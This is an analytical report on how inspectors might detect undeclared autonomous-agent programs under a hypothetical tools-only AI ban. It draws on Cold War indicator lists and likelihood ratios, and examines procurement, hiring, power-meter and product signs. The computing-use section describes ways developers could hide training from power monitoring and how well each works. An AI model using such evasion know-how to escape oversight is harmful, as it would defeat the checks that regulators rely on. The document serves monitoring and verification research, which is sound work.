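# Combining weak signs to detect undeclared AI agent programs

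## What an undeclared agent program is and why no single sign reveals it

An undeclared agent program is an organised effort to build autonomous general AI agents, hidden from those entitled to know of it. The term makes sense only if an agreement or law lets developers build AI tools but forbids general-purpose systems that act on their own. No such rule exists yet. Under one, inspectors could visit declared laboratories, but they would have a harder time with a laboratory that had declared nothing, or one that showed them its tools and kept its agents in another building. Such a project would leave ordinary traces visible from outside, such as an order for chips, a job advertisement, a power bill, a product slightly more capable than it should be, or a remark by a former employee. Each of these has an innocent explanation that is usually right, so analysts would have to judge the traces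 together and estimate the probability that a program exists.

### Agents, tools and the blurred line between them

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. An agent told to cut a company's cloud bill might read the accounts, write and run scripts, fix the ones that fail, and continue for hours before anyone looks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the rise of such systems to 2025, when coding products like Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to automate software tasks that take hours. A tool system is an AI system that does only bounded tasks that a person sets and checks, such as translating a contract or flagging a shadow on an X-ray. Permitted work is the lawful, declared development of tool systems.

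These definitions blur in practice, mainly because a tool system may call other software. For example, a system that handles invoices might read a bill, look up the supplier in a database, draft a payment and wait for a clerk to approve it. To make it reliable, the developer trains the underlying model to write database queries, read the results, recover from errors and finish ten steps in the right order. A developer of agents trains for the same skills, on the same chips and quite possibly with the same engineers. The two products differ in how long the system may run unsupervised, what permissions it holds and whether it picks its own next task. These differences are introduced late in development and take little work. Removing the clerk's approval and adding a short program that feeds the model's output back to it as new input would move the invoice system some way towards being an agent.

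An analyst can look for broad training as a sign of a general agent, since a narrow agent that processes invoices does not need training in web browsing or negotiation. But a general-purpose assistant also uses those skills, and it remains a tool as long as a person sets and checks each task. Whether the work is permitted therefore depends largely on how people run the finished system, which is what outsiders see least well.

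### Three kinds of violator

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the fullest public treatment of how governments might catch violators. It considers a ban on research that advances frontier AI, which is wider than a ban on agents, but much of its analysis applies to both because Scher leaves open exactly which research would be covered. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

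Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project, a Manhattan Project for AI, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centers. Verifiers may not even suspect it exists. The second is an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is well known, highly competent and generally law-abiding. The third is a small rogue group of academics or other researchers, possibly driven by ideology. It would have few resources and would progress slowly or through some new approach, if at all.

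Established developers, states and small groups are hard to detect for different reasons. An established developer leaves plenty of traces, but has a lawful reason for nearly every purchase and new employee. A state can route its purchases through ministries and recruit without advertising. A small group may need too little to attract notice. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centers.) But Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a group that wanted to push the frontier would need more computing and would become easier to find.

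Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors, automated code review and the pre-registration of research plans. Five apply to declared chips, such as software that classifies what the chips are running. All 17 require an owner who is known to the authorities and lets them in, which a hidden project lacks. Three more try to keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. The other eight target covert projects: whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known targets, intelligence gathering to find unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, polygraphs, sting operations, and public statements by leaders that secret work is a serious offence. Scher concedes that such statements are not really verification.

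### Five families of signs

The signs such mechanisms might find fall into five groups. Procurement signs are purchases of chips, servers, cooling equipment, electricity and rented computing. Hiring signs include job offers, the movements of known researchers and people who stop publishing. Computing signs are the amount and pattern of processing an organisation runs, which power draw or the workload on a rented chip may partly reveal. Product signs are behaviours of a released system, especially abilities that its declared training does not explain. Informant reports are accounts from employees, suppliers, acquaintances and others of what they saw or heard.

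None of these signs is decisive alone. Even unexplained ability, which seems the strongest, is ambiguous. Scher points out that researchers cannot yet reliably predict a model's capabilities from what went into it, and that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, so a surprising score justifies only further investigation. Some signs may also become less useful. Most AI research still needs human experts as well as computing, but Scher expects AI systems to take over much of it. A hidden project could then avoid most of the hiring that might have revealed it.

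### How weak evidence counts

An indicator is an observable event or condition that is more likely if an undeclared program exists than if it does not. An order for 500 chips qualifies even if secret agent developers place such orders only slightly more often than everybody else. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the observation is if a program exists. It is the probability of the observation if a program exists, divided by its probability if none does. A ratio of 1 means that the observation carries no information. The further the ratio is from 1, the greater the indicator's diagnosticity, which is how well it separates the two hypotheses.

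The other quantity an analyst needs is the base rate, which is how common undeclared programs are among the organisations watched. People tend to overlook it, and a medical test shows why it matters. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 9% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 divided by 9, or 10, which is fairly high. If all 1,000 people are tested, 9 of the 10 sick people test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has roughly a 9 in 98 chance of being ill, or about 9%. The 89 healthy people who test positive are false alarms, which in the AI case would be innocent organisations flagged as suspects.

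A second positive result, from a test of the same quality, would raise the chance to about one in two, provided the two tests don't go wrong for the same reasons. All-source fusion combines information of every kind (human, technical, commercial, public) into one judgment. It is useful because several weak signs can together be strong enough to act on. However, two tests that share a flaw provide little more evidence than one.

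Nobody knows the base rate for undeclared agent programs, because no ban exists. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. But this is a share of effort, and if one large secret project accounted for most of what remained, the share of monitored organisations breaking the ban would be far smaller.

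### Rules and talks in late 2026

As of early December 2026, companies build and sell agents openly, and no agreement in force anywhere restricts developers to building tools. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines on how organisations can deploy agents safely, which presupposes that agents are legal. Stricter schemes exist only as proposals, and the main ones do not base their restrictions on whether a system is a tool or an agent.

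The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. It would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

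The draft is looser than a tools-only rule in that people could keep using existing AI, presumably including existing agents. It is stricter on training, because training even a harmless tool could exceed the limit. The cap on chips also leaves a gap, because a cluster half the permitted size would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's sample. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement is missing.

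US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and would punish individual violators with up to 20 years in prison.

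The bill's provision on "precursor" traits is the closest to the problem of hidden agents. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, the bill lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names others, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. A closely supervised tool could have some of these abilities. Reason also notes that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research, so by their own description the ban would cover systems already in use. If leading developers are in breach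 from the first day, evidence that a company has such a system does not distinguish a secret violator from the others.

Gioino (2026) reported on December 2, in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Casar has talked of a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and he thinks this version might win some Republican votes. President Trump would be another obstacle. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

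Trump's government has nonetheless been talking to China. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to open talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, found former American officials in favour, partly because talks would give Washington some insight into China's advances and weak points. The first session took place in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Both governments then announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

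At a further summit in Shenzhen on November 19, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", in the words of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An incident channel depends on each side choosing to report. Nothing announced so far gives either country a right to inspect the other, although Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement on "basic inspections".

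### The missing step

These proposals contain little on intelligence analysis. The draft treaty relies on the intelligence services of its member states. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, according to its summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems, but the summary includes nothing on how to find a developer who stays hidden. A strategy paper by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, lists the ability to observe frontier AI abroad and technology for verifying agreements among the things the United States should build now.

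Scher goes furthest, concluding that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects, but covers these methods in only three short paragraphs. Scher recommends rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, on the model of a US securities program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests that intelligence services could look at communications, chip rentals, hiring and people close to the researchers, but warns that AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programs because only chips and data centers have much of a physical footprint. This advice is useful for collecting evidence, but not for estimating how likely it is that evidence an analyst already has, such as a chip rental, two job offers and an anonymous letter, indicates a secret program.

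Other fields have worked on that problem for decades. Military staffs listed signs that an attack was coming, nuclear inspectors learned to compare trade records and satellite pictures with what a state had declared, and psychologists tested whether analysts' procedures improve their judgment. Nobody designed these methods for software, and detecting a model that fits on a few dozen chips is very different from detecting a tank division or a centrifuge hall.

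## Indicator lists: how Cold War warning staffs decided what to watch

Cold War warning staffs also needed to know in advance which reports about the Soviet Union would matter, because they received them every day and most had innocent explanations. They therefore wrote indicator lists, which set out what the Soviet Union would have to do before it could attack and what traces each action would leave.

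In the United States this work belonged to the Watch Committee, a panel of senior officers from the main intelligence agencies. According to the CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons*, its mission was to look for preparations for an imminent attack on the United States, its overseas forces or its allies. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators* is an insider's account of the system in the late 1950s. A permanent staff of 25 at the National Indications Center screened incoming reports from Friday to Monday. Each agency held its own review on Tuesday, and on Wednesday morning the committee met for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions at the table. Desk analysts commented on the full report on Thursday, and printed copies went out on Friday. Patton admitted that the cycle was sometimes cumbersome, but thought it taught the agencies to settle their differences quickly. In one crisis, a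 conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned.

### How to make a list

Patton defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets had to take before they were ready to fight, and an indication as evidence that they were taking it. This definition of an indicator is narrower than the general one, but it usefully separates the action from the evidence for it. For example, an army has to move fuel forward before it advances, but a foreign observer may miss the fuel, or may see tanker trucks that are only heading to a harvest.

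An indicator list starts with the steps an adversary cannot avoid. Cynthia Grabo, a strategic warning analyst at the US Department of Defense for 30 years, wrote the best-known handbook on the subject in the early 1970s. It was secret at the time and was published in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. She also published a short public guide, *Warning Intelligence* (1987). The handbook gives three sources for a list: logic and long historical precedent, knowledge of the adversary's military doctrine, and the adversary's behaviour in recent wars and crises.

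Patton's colleagues sorted the steps into four stages. Long-range steps build a military capability, not necessarily with any intent to use it. Medium-range steps make a country ready for any eventuality. Short-range steps put forces on alert and move them into position for a particular attack. The last steps come immediately before the attack. Later steps are generally more urgent and more expensive, so they are harder to explain as anything but preparation for war.

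Next, the list-maker turns each step into something a person could see. For example, a government that expected nuclear retaliation would try to protect its cities, so people in Moscow might notice closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places. The list-maker then assigns these civil defence signs to a collector, in this case the US embassy staff, who would pass the stations anyway. Patton planned separate lists for embassy staff, travellers looking out of train windows, and people monitoring Soviet broadcasts and radar. Other lists would name military units for which any activity would be significant, such as an air transport unit suspected of carrying nuclear weapons.

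The staff also has to establish what is normal, because a closed subway station means little to someone who doesn't know how often stations close for repairs. Patton suggested routinely monitoring selected targets, including some that were unimportant in themselves, just to notice changes. The staff recorded changes on long paper charts and on cards filed by subject, date and apparent target of attack. It also wrote summaries that included both positive and negative indications.

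Finally, the committee looked for patterns in the evidence as a whole. When one major indicator appeared, the staff told collectors to look for the others that should accompany it. Patton wanted warnings to progress from general unease to a conditional warning that war might be near if certain further steps followed, and then to an unconditional warning.

Grabo's main cautions concern how analysts use a finished list. An action that an adversary must take before attacking should outweigh one that is merely compatible with an attack. Hostile newspaper articles may precede a war, but they also accompany ordinary quarrels, and a government can attack without them. It must, however, fill an understrength division with men before sending it into a long campaign, so if the men are still at home, that is good evidence that no such campaign is about to begin. But a necessary step is weak evidence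 of an attack if armies also take it in peacetime, as they do when they order food. The most useful signs are steps that an attacker must take and that others seldom do, and analysts can express the strength of such a sign as a likelihood ratio.

She also warned against treating a count of lit indicators as a judgment. Having 20 of 50 indicators lit does not mean a 40% chance of war, because one large military exercise might account for all 20, or a single missing step might outweigh them. Patton had similar doubts about proposals for a machine that would store weighted reports and give a "temperature" reading, since the reports were uncertain and the weights even more so. He did not rule out such machines forever.

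### Czechoslovakia in 1968

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party and began to relax its control over the press, parliament and elections. On the night of August 20 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded with about 250,000 men. American intelligence had watched most of the preparations.

In May 1968, Soviet troops in Poland moved towards the Czechoslovak border, which the CIA read as sabre-rattling to make Dubček slow his reforms, according to the CIA historian Donald Steury in the CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence* (2009). From June, the Soviet Union held a series of exercises that disguised the build-up. Steury, drawing on a 1970 article by Grabo, describes a supply exercise that began on July 23 as the most ominous. The Soviets recalled reservists, took trucks from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to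 Ukraine. A real campaign needs all of that, while an exercise can usually manage with less.

At the end of July most of the Soviet troops who had been exercising in Czechoslovakia left, but they stopped just outside the country and their route signs stayed up. Around August 3 the CIA's Office of Strategic Research reported that the Soviet command had prepared enough to intervene "if that is deemed necessary by the political leadership".

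The political signs suggested that the Soviets would not invade. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders had just met in the border town of Čierna and apparently reached an understanding. A summit in Bratislava on August 3 produced a bland statement of solidarity. The Soviet press then stopped attacking Czechoslovakia for two weeks, and most of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, went on holiday near the Black Sea. Fear of an invasion subsided in Washington. Most American analysts had expected Soviet restraint all along, partly because they thought Moscow worried about the effects of crushing another East European reform movement.

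On August 20 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, learned from a news agency report that the Politburo had been recalled for an urgent meeting. Together with the military alert, this suggested to him that an invasion was coming, and he told President Johnson so that day. Johnson, who knew that Washington and Moscow were due to announce arms talks the next day, replied that the meeting was about the United States. Helms did not know about the planned announcement. Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport that night. Helms had the military evidence and Johnson had a plausible innocent explanation for the political evidence, but nobody had put the two together beforehand.

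The CIA history argues that this was not a failure of warning, because accurate warnings had arrived all summer and nobody had withdrawn them. This is an agency's account of its own record, so it deserves some caution, but it does concede that the invasion surprised much of the intelligence community. *From Spring Part Two*, a declassified National Security Agency history, answers "yes and no" to whether warning failed. It mentions a scholar's opinion that the warning system the Defense Intelligence Agency later developed would almost certainly have raised the alarm. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between full success and complete failure. 1968 seems to belong near the middle, because analysts correctly judged the Soviet army's capabilities but most of them misjudged Soviet leaders' intentions.

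A better list may not have helped. According to the CIA, Soviet leaders did not decide to invade until August 18, so for most of the summer there was no decision to discover. Patton had already written that in a local crisis the build-up may be as complete as it will ever be before any leader has decided to use it, and that a list can then do little more than narrow the search for evidence of the decision.

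### Operation RYAN and the 1983 war scare

The Soviet Union had its own lists. At a secret meeting in May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told senior officials that the United States was preparing for a possible nuclear first strike. According to the Nuclear Museum, he announced an intelligence program to detect it, which relied mainly on Soviet officers stationed abroad. The program, named RYAN from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, started collecting after Andropov had in effect stated its conclusion.

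The KGB shared the work with East Germany's security service, the Stasi. The Wilson Center's *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984) records talks that August about a new system for detecting war preparations early. A KGB catalogue from the same year survives in the Stasi's files and is translated as the Wilson Center's *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984). Its 40 pages cover political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* puts the number of indicators at 292. Many concern offices and buildings in and around Washington, and one place to watch was the White House parking lot. The lot could be full at midnight because officials were preparing for nuclear war or because they were dealing with a budget dispute.

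Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent the signs they found because Moscow had asked for them. Headquarters then took the reports as grounds for more concern. Moscow also told them to watch the price paid to blood donors, on the theory that a country expecting casualties would buy more blood. British donors are unpaid, so whoever wrote that entry had not checked what was normal in Britain.

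The KGB also used a computer model of the kind Patton had hesitated over. Business Insider quotes a secret American review, which found that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements and that the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare. It helped shape Soviet leaders' view of the strategic balance with the United States. Even a model that large can be badly wrong if the people who choose the weights already expect an attack.

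The war scare peaked in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated nuclear launch procedures. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote the review that Business Insider quotes, which is dated February 15, 1990. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that seeks the release of government records, published it after a 12-year effort. The board read hundreds of documents and, according to the archive's records, conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It described the Warsaw Pact's response to the exercise as "unparalleled in scale" and thought that Soviet military leaders might seriously have feared that NATO would use the exercise as cover for a real attack.

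According to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*, Soviet actions included moving nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, flying far more reconnaissance missions than usual and suspending air traffic. Warsaw Pact air defence brigades went on alert, which the CIA dismissed at the time as a standard response to an exercise.

According to the Wilson Center, some historians consider this the worst moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others find it much less dramatic. The board interviewed Western officials, and the surviving catalogue dates from the year after Able Archer, so neither is proof that RYAN's indicators caused the alarm. The design was poor regardless, because officers who are given a list of signs of attack and ordered to report them will find some.

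Exercises misled people in both cases. They covered a real invasion in 1968, but the 1983 exercise did not hide an attack. Patton had advised warning officers to treat every exercise as a possible rehearsal for an attack. That would have been good advice in 1968, but the Soviets seem to have done much the same in 1983. He relied on joint review by several agencies to restrain officers who became zealots in the hunt for indications, which is a reasonable safeguard if the agencies are free to disagree.

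### A draft list for an agent program

Patton's questions also apply to an undeclared agent program: what must the developers do, which steps would they take only after deciding to break the rule, and what could an outsider accept as evidence? The answers below come from reasoning about how developers build agents, since there is no violator to study.

| Step | Possible trace | Necessary? | Shared with permitted work? |
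|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assemble computing capacity | Chip orders, power connections, rented servers | Yes, but perhaps not much | Fully |
| 2. Obtain a capable base model | A large training run, or the download of a published model | Yes | Fully |
| 3. Bring in people who can train agents | Job offers, researchers who move or stop publishing | Yes, for now | Largely |
| 4. Build practice environments, such as simulated offices and websites where a model attempts tasks and receives scores | Contracts with suppliers, requests for experts to write tasks | Usually | Largely, though tools need a narrower range |
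| 5. Train the model on long, varied tasks | Chips that alternate between generating attempts and updating the model | Usually, unless the base model already has the skills | Partly |
| 6. Conceal the work | Front companies, split orders, an undeclared site | Yes, in some form | Partly, because companies protect trade secrets |
| 7. Add a control loop, memory and standing permissions | Source code, access records, an insider's account | Yes, in some form | Partly, because tools use some of the same parts |
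| 8. Test long runs without supervision | Logs with no human approvals, an insider's account | In practice, yes | Little, if the rules require people to check each task |
| 9. Use the agents internally | Software accounts that choose and carry out their own work | No, but a likely purpose | Little |

A company that makes invoice software on a large scale could match the first five rows without breaking any rule, and ordinary concern for trade secrets might make it partly match the sixth. A tally would therefore be especially misleading here. The early steps are necessary, so an analyst who confirmed that one was missing would learn something important. But that is hard to confirm, because a small cluster of chips is easy to overlook and almost anyone can download a published model. The last three rows best separate agents from tools, but they describe activity inside the organisation, where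 usually only an employee or an inspector would see it.

Concealment deserves more attention than its place in the middle of the list suggests. Patton looked for actions that took enough effort or money to imply a commitment, and hiding takes both. A lawful developer can buy chips openly and declare the site, so it has little reason to pay a premium to three intermediaries and install the chips in a warehouse registered to a furniture company. The reason may still be innocent, such as fear of industrial espionage, and the analyst should ask about it before treating the arrangement as evidence of agents. The arrangement might also conceal some other offence, like tax fraud.

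To avoid RYAN's mistake, each entry should also include a sign that the work is permitted, so that collectors have a reason to report such evidence. A collector who follows hiring, for example, should report engineers hired to build approval screens as well as those with experience training agents. A collector who examines practice environments should report whether the tasks are narrow enough for the declared product.

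### Where the comparison with armies fails

Armies rarely mobilise, and in peacetime most soldiers are in barracks, most reservists are at home and civilian trucks carry civilian goods. A warning staff can therefore learn over years what is normal and notice changes. AI developers have no similarly stable baseline, because their ordinary business includes replacing chips with better ones, hiring and losing researchers, changing training methods and releasing products with new abilities. A developer that doubles its computing capacity in a year may only be keeping up with its competitors.

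Analysts could compare each developer with similar declared developers over the same months, rather than with its own past. A developer that doubled its capacity would not stand out if its rivals had done the same, but one that bought as many chips as its rivals and sold far less would. This would work best for established companies, because a secret state laboratory has few declared peers and a small group of researchers may be too unusual to compare with anyone.

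The timing also differs. Mobilising an army for an invasion disrupts the economy and cannot easily be sustained for years, and the attack itself is eventually visible. An agent program could stay nearly ready indefinitely, with a lawful tool as its public product, because the last step is so small. The invasion of Czechoslovakia came about two days after the decision, but it took months of visible preparation. An AI developer's preparation may be the same whether or not anyone ever decides to build an agent. An indicator list could show that a developer is able to break the rule, but this is true of nearly every competent toolmaker.

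Patton reported that his colleagues had failed to write a satisfactory list for Soviet missiles, but expected to succeed once they had more experience with American ones. Analysts of AI can already gain such experience because companies build agents openly. Researchers could record how many chips, people and practice environments the work requires before any ban makes developers hide it. They would have to keep the record current, since Patton found that lists often became obsolete quickly. If AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects, the third row of the table will no longer describe a necessary step.

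## How well each sign separates agent programs from permitted work

Analysts with an indicator list still need to know how much weight to give each sign, which depends on how often permitted developers show it too. Suppose that 90% of agent programs buy simulated practice environments for their models, and that 45% of permitted developers also do. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 45, or 2. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured either.

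If only 9% of permitted developers bought environments, the ratio would be 10, and if 80% did, it would be about 1.1, even though the agent programs behave identically in all three cases. Secrecy can also weaken the sign. If half of the agent programs that would have bought environments built their own instead, only 45% of agent programs would buy any, and a purchase would not help distinguish them from permitted developers.

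### Procurement

Practice environments look like a better sign than chip orders, because developers buy them to teach models particular skills. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a single task usually cost between $200 and $2,000. A simulated website cost around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost $300,000. They also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

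The market kept growing in 2026. In July the training-data company Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The same week, another supplier, Bespoke Labs, announced that it had raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

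These figures show that buying environments is normal for large developers, but they don't measure the share of all developers that do it. They also include companies that build agents openly, and a tools-only rule would force those companies to stop or hide. Under a ban, the share of lawful toolmakers that buy environments could therefore be well below the share of developers that buy them today.

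The environments' contents are often ambiguous too. Barber and Denain found fast growth in office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which a closely supervised tool might also do. Some buyers use environments to test models or to produce examples for other kinds of training. One founder said it would be hard to know which of these a customer was doing, so even a cooperative seller may be unable to say.

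A purchase of environments would be stronger evidence of an agent program if the seller's records showed how many steps each task takes and whether any step needs a simulated person's approval. Secrecy about the purchase adds limited evidence, because competition also leads developers to keep their work secret. It explains why buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive environments and why developers build others in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

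### Hiring

Job advertisements are public and easy to count. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that 4.2% of postings mentioned AI at the end of 2025. About a quarter of such postings mention it only for show, according to Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter count and found that 2.6% of American postings in 2025 required AI skills and 0.23% listed agent-related skills.

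The 0.23% rate overstates the sign's usefulness because it is a share of all vacancies, including those for nurses and drivers. Among AI vacancies, the share is about 9%. If a toolmaker advertised 20 AI jobs, and each had an independent 9% chance of mentioning agents, the chance that at least one would do so is about 85%. Even if every agent program placed such an advertisement, a program would be only about 1.2 times as likely to do so as a toolmaker of that size. Analysts would have to compare employers with similar numbers of vacancies, or they would mostly be detecting large companies.

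Job titles are even less useful. In *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, Hatton and Lowney counted more than 86,000 postings in 2025 that named agent skills. Long-established engineering jobs, such as software developer and machine learning engineer, dominated the list. The 1,000 largest American companies placed about 30% of the postings, and the top recruiters included consultancies that build agents for clients.

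Tracking researchers' job changes may work better than counting job advertisements. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an intelligence service to notice some of their moves. If five specialists in training agents joined a company that makes only subtitles, their move would be worth investigating. But they may be good engineers who wanted a quieter job, and a secret program that adapts a published model might not need such senior specialists.

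### Computing use

When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether an inspector who does not trust the operator could detect this cycle with a meter on the facility's power supply.

The researchers had no measurements from real facilities, so they simulated them. In each simulated data center, one large job took 90% of the computing power and several small training jobs took the rest. The large job was either training a model or serving users. Serving has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. The rhythm of real training also drifts, for instance when a chip overheats and slows the others, so the researchers used Viterbi tracking. This method cuts the power record into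 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and finds the strongest path that changes frequency only gradually. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the serving records would trigger it.

The tracker detected between 96% and 100% of five-minute training records, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. The likelihood ratio is nearly 100. The meter needs only to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

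Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still caught at least 95% of the records. The best disguise was drastically varying the amount of work in each training step. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of five-minute records, but a test that combined a whole day's records caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small experiment on a real chip, this disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well. A large battery between the chips and the meter might hide the rhythm more cheaply, but the researchers did not simulate one. They also warn that some innocent activity has a similar rhythm, including the chips' own power management and processing stored requests in batches.

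The ratio of nearly 100 applies only to distinguishing sites that train a large model from sites that serve users, and toolmakers also train models. Suppose that every agent program and 90% of toolmakers train something large in a given month. The meter would flag 96% of the agent programs and about 87% of the toolmakers, so the ratio between them would be 1.1, and a better meter would hardly improve it.

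Agent training can also look less like training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, using the same software that serves users, and the developer then updates the model according to the attempts' scores. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which generation took 70% to over 90% of the time for each training step, and reports 49% and 58% for its own. In an experiment on software tasks in *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training agents more efficiently, generation took 81.8% of the time even though it had four times as many chips as updating.

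A meter on the generating chips alone might therefore record something close to ordinary service. A meter on the whole site would have a better chance of detecting the training, because Kimpson and colleagues' tracker still detected training when it was only a fifth of the load. But their simulation did not include reinforcement learning, in which the updating chips may sit idle while they wait for new attempts.

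Inspectors with closer access can better distinguish kinds of work. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current in a chip's supply cable and separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier. This method still does not reveal what the training is for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its user, model and data, record whether its output feeds into training, and let an outside auditor check the log. The auditor could then see that a supposed serving job was really generating attempts for an agent to learn from. Dean and Larsen estimate that extra safeguards could limit the error in such accounts to about 6%, but a hidden site would keep no such log.

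### Product behaviour

Agent-like products were common well before 2026. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, describes 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of that year. Of these, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. The index covers only agents, so it can't show what share of all AI products they made up. Businesses were slower to use them. In a 2025 survey reported by Stanford HAI, about two-thirds or more of respondents said their organisations used no agents even in the departments where use was most common, such as IT.

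A tester would look for a product that finishes long tasks without asking for help, or that has skills its declared training does not explain, but both signs have innocent explanations. Thirteen of the indexed products are platforms for office work. They need close human direction while a customer designs a workflow but much less once it is running, so the same product could look like a tool in a demonstration and an agent in use. Most of the products also run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an unexpected skill may come from the supplier's model.

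Testers could deal with the supplier problem by giving the same tasks to the product and its underlying model. If a translation product were far better than its underlying model at booking travel across ten websites, somebody probably trained it to do that. The comparison would help with a declared company that built its tool and its hidden agent from the same model, but not with a secret laboratory, which has no reason to release anything.

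### Informants

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Their judgment concerns how often violators would be caught, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how many false or mistaken reports come from lawful companies. There are no figures on such reports for AI.

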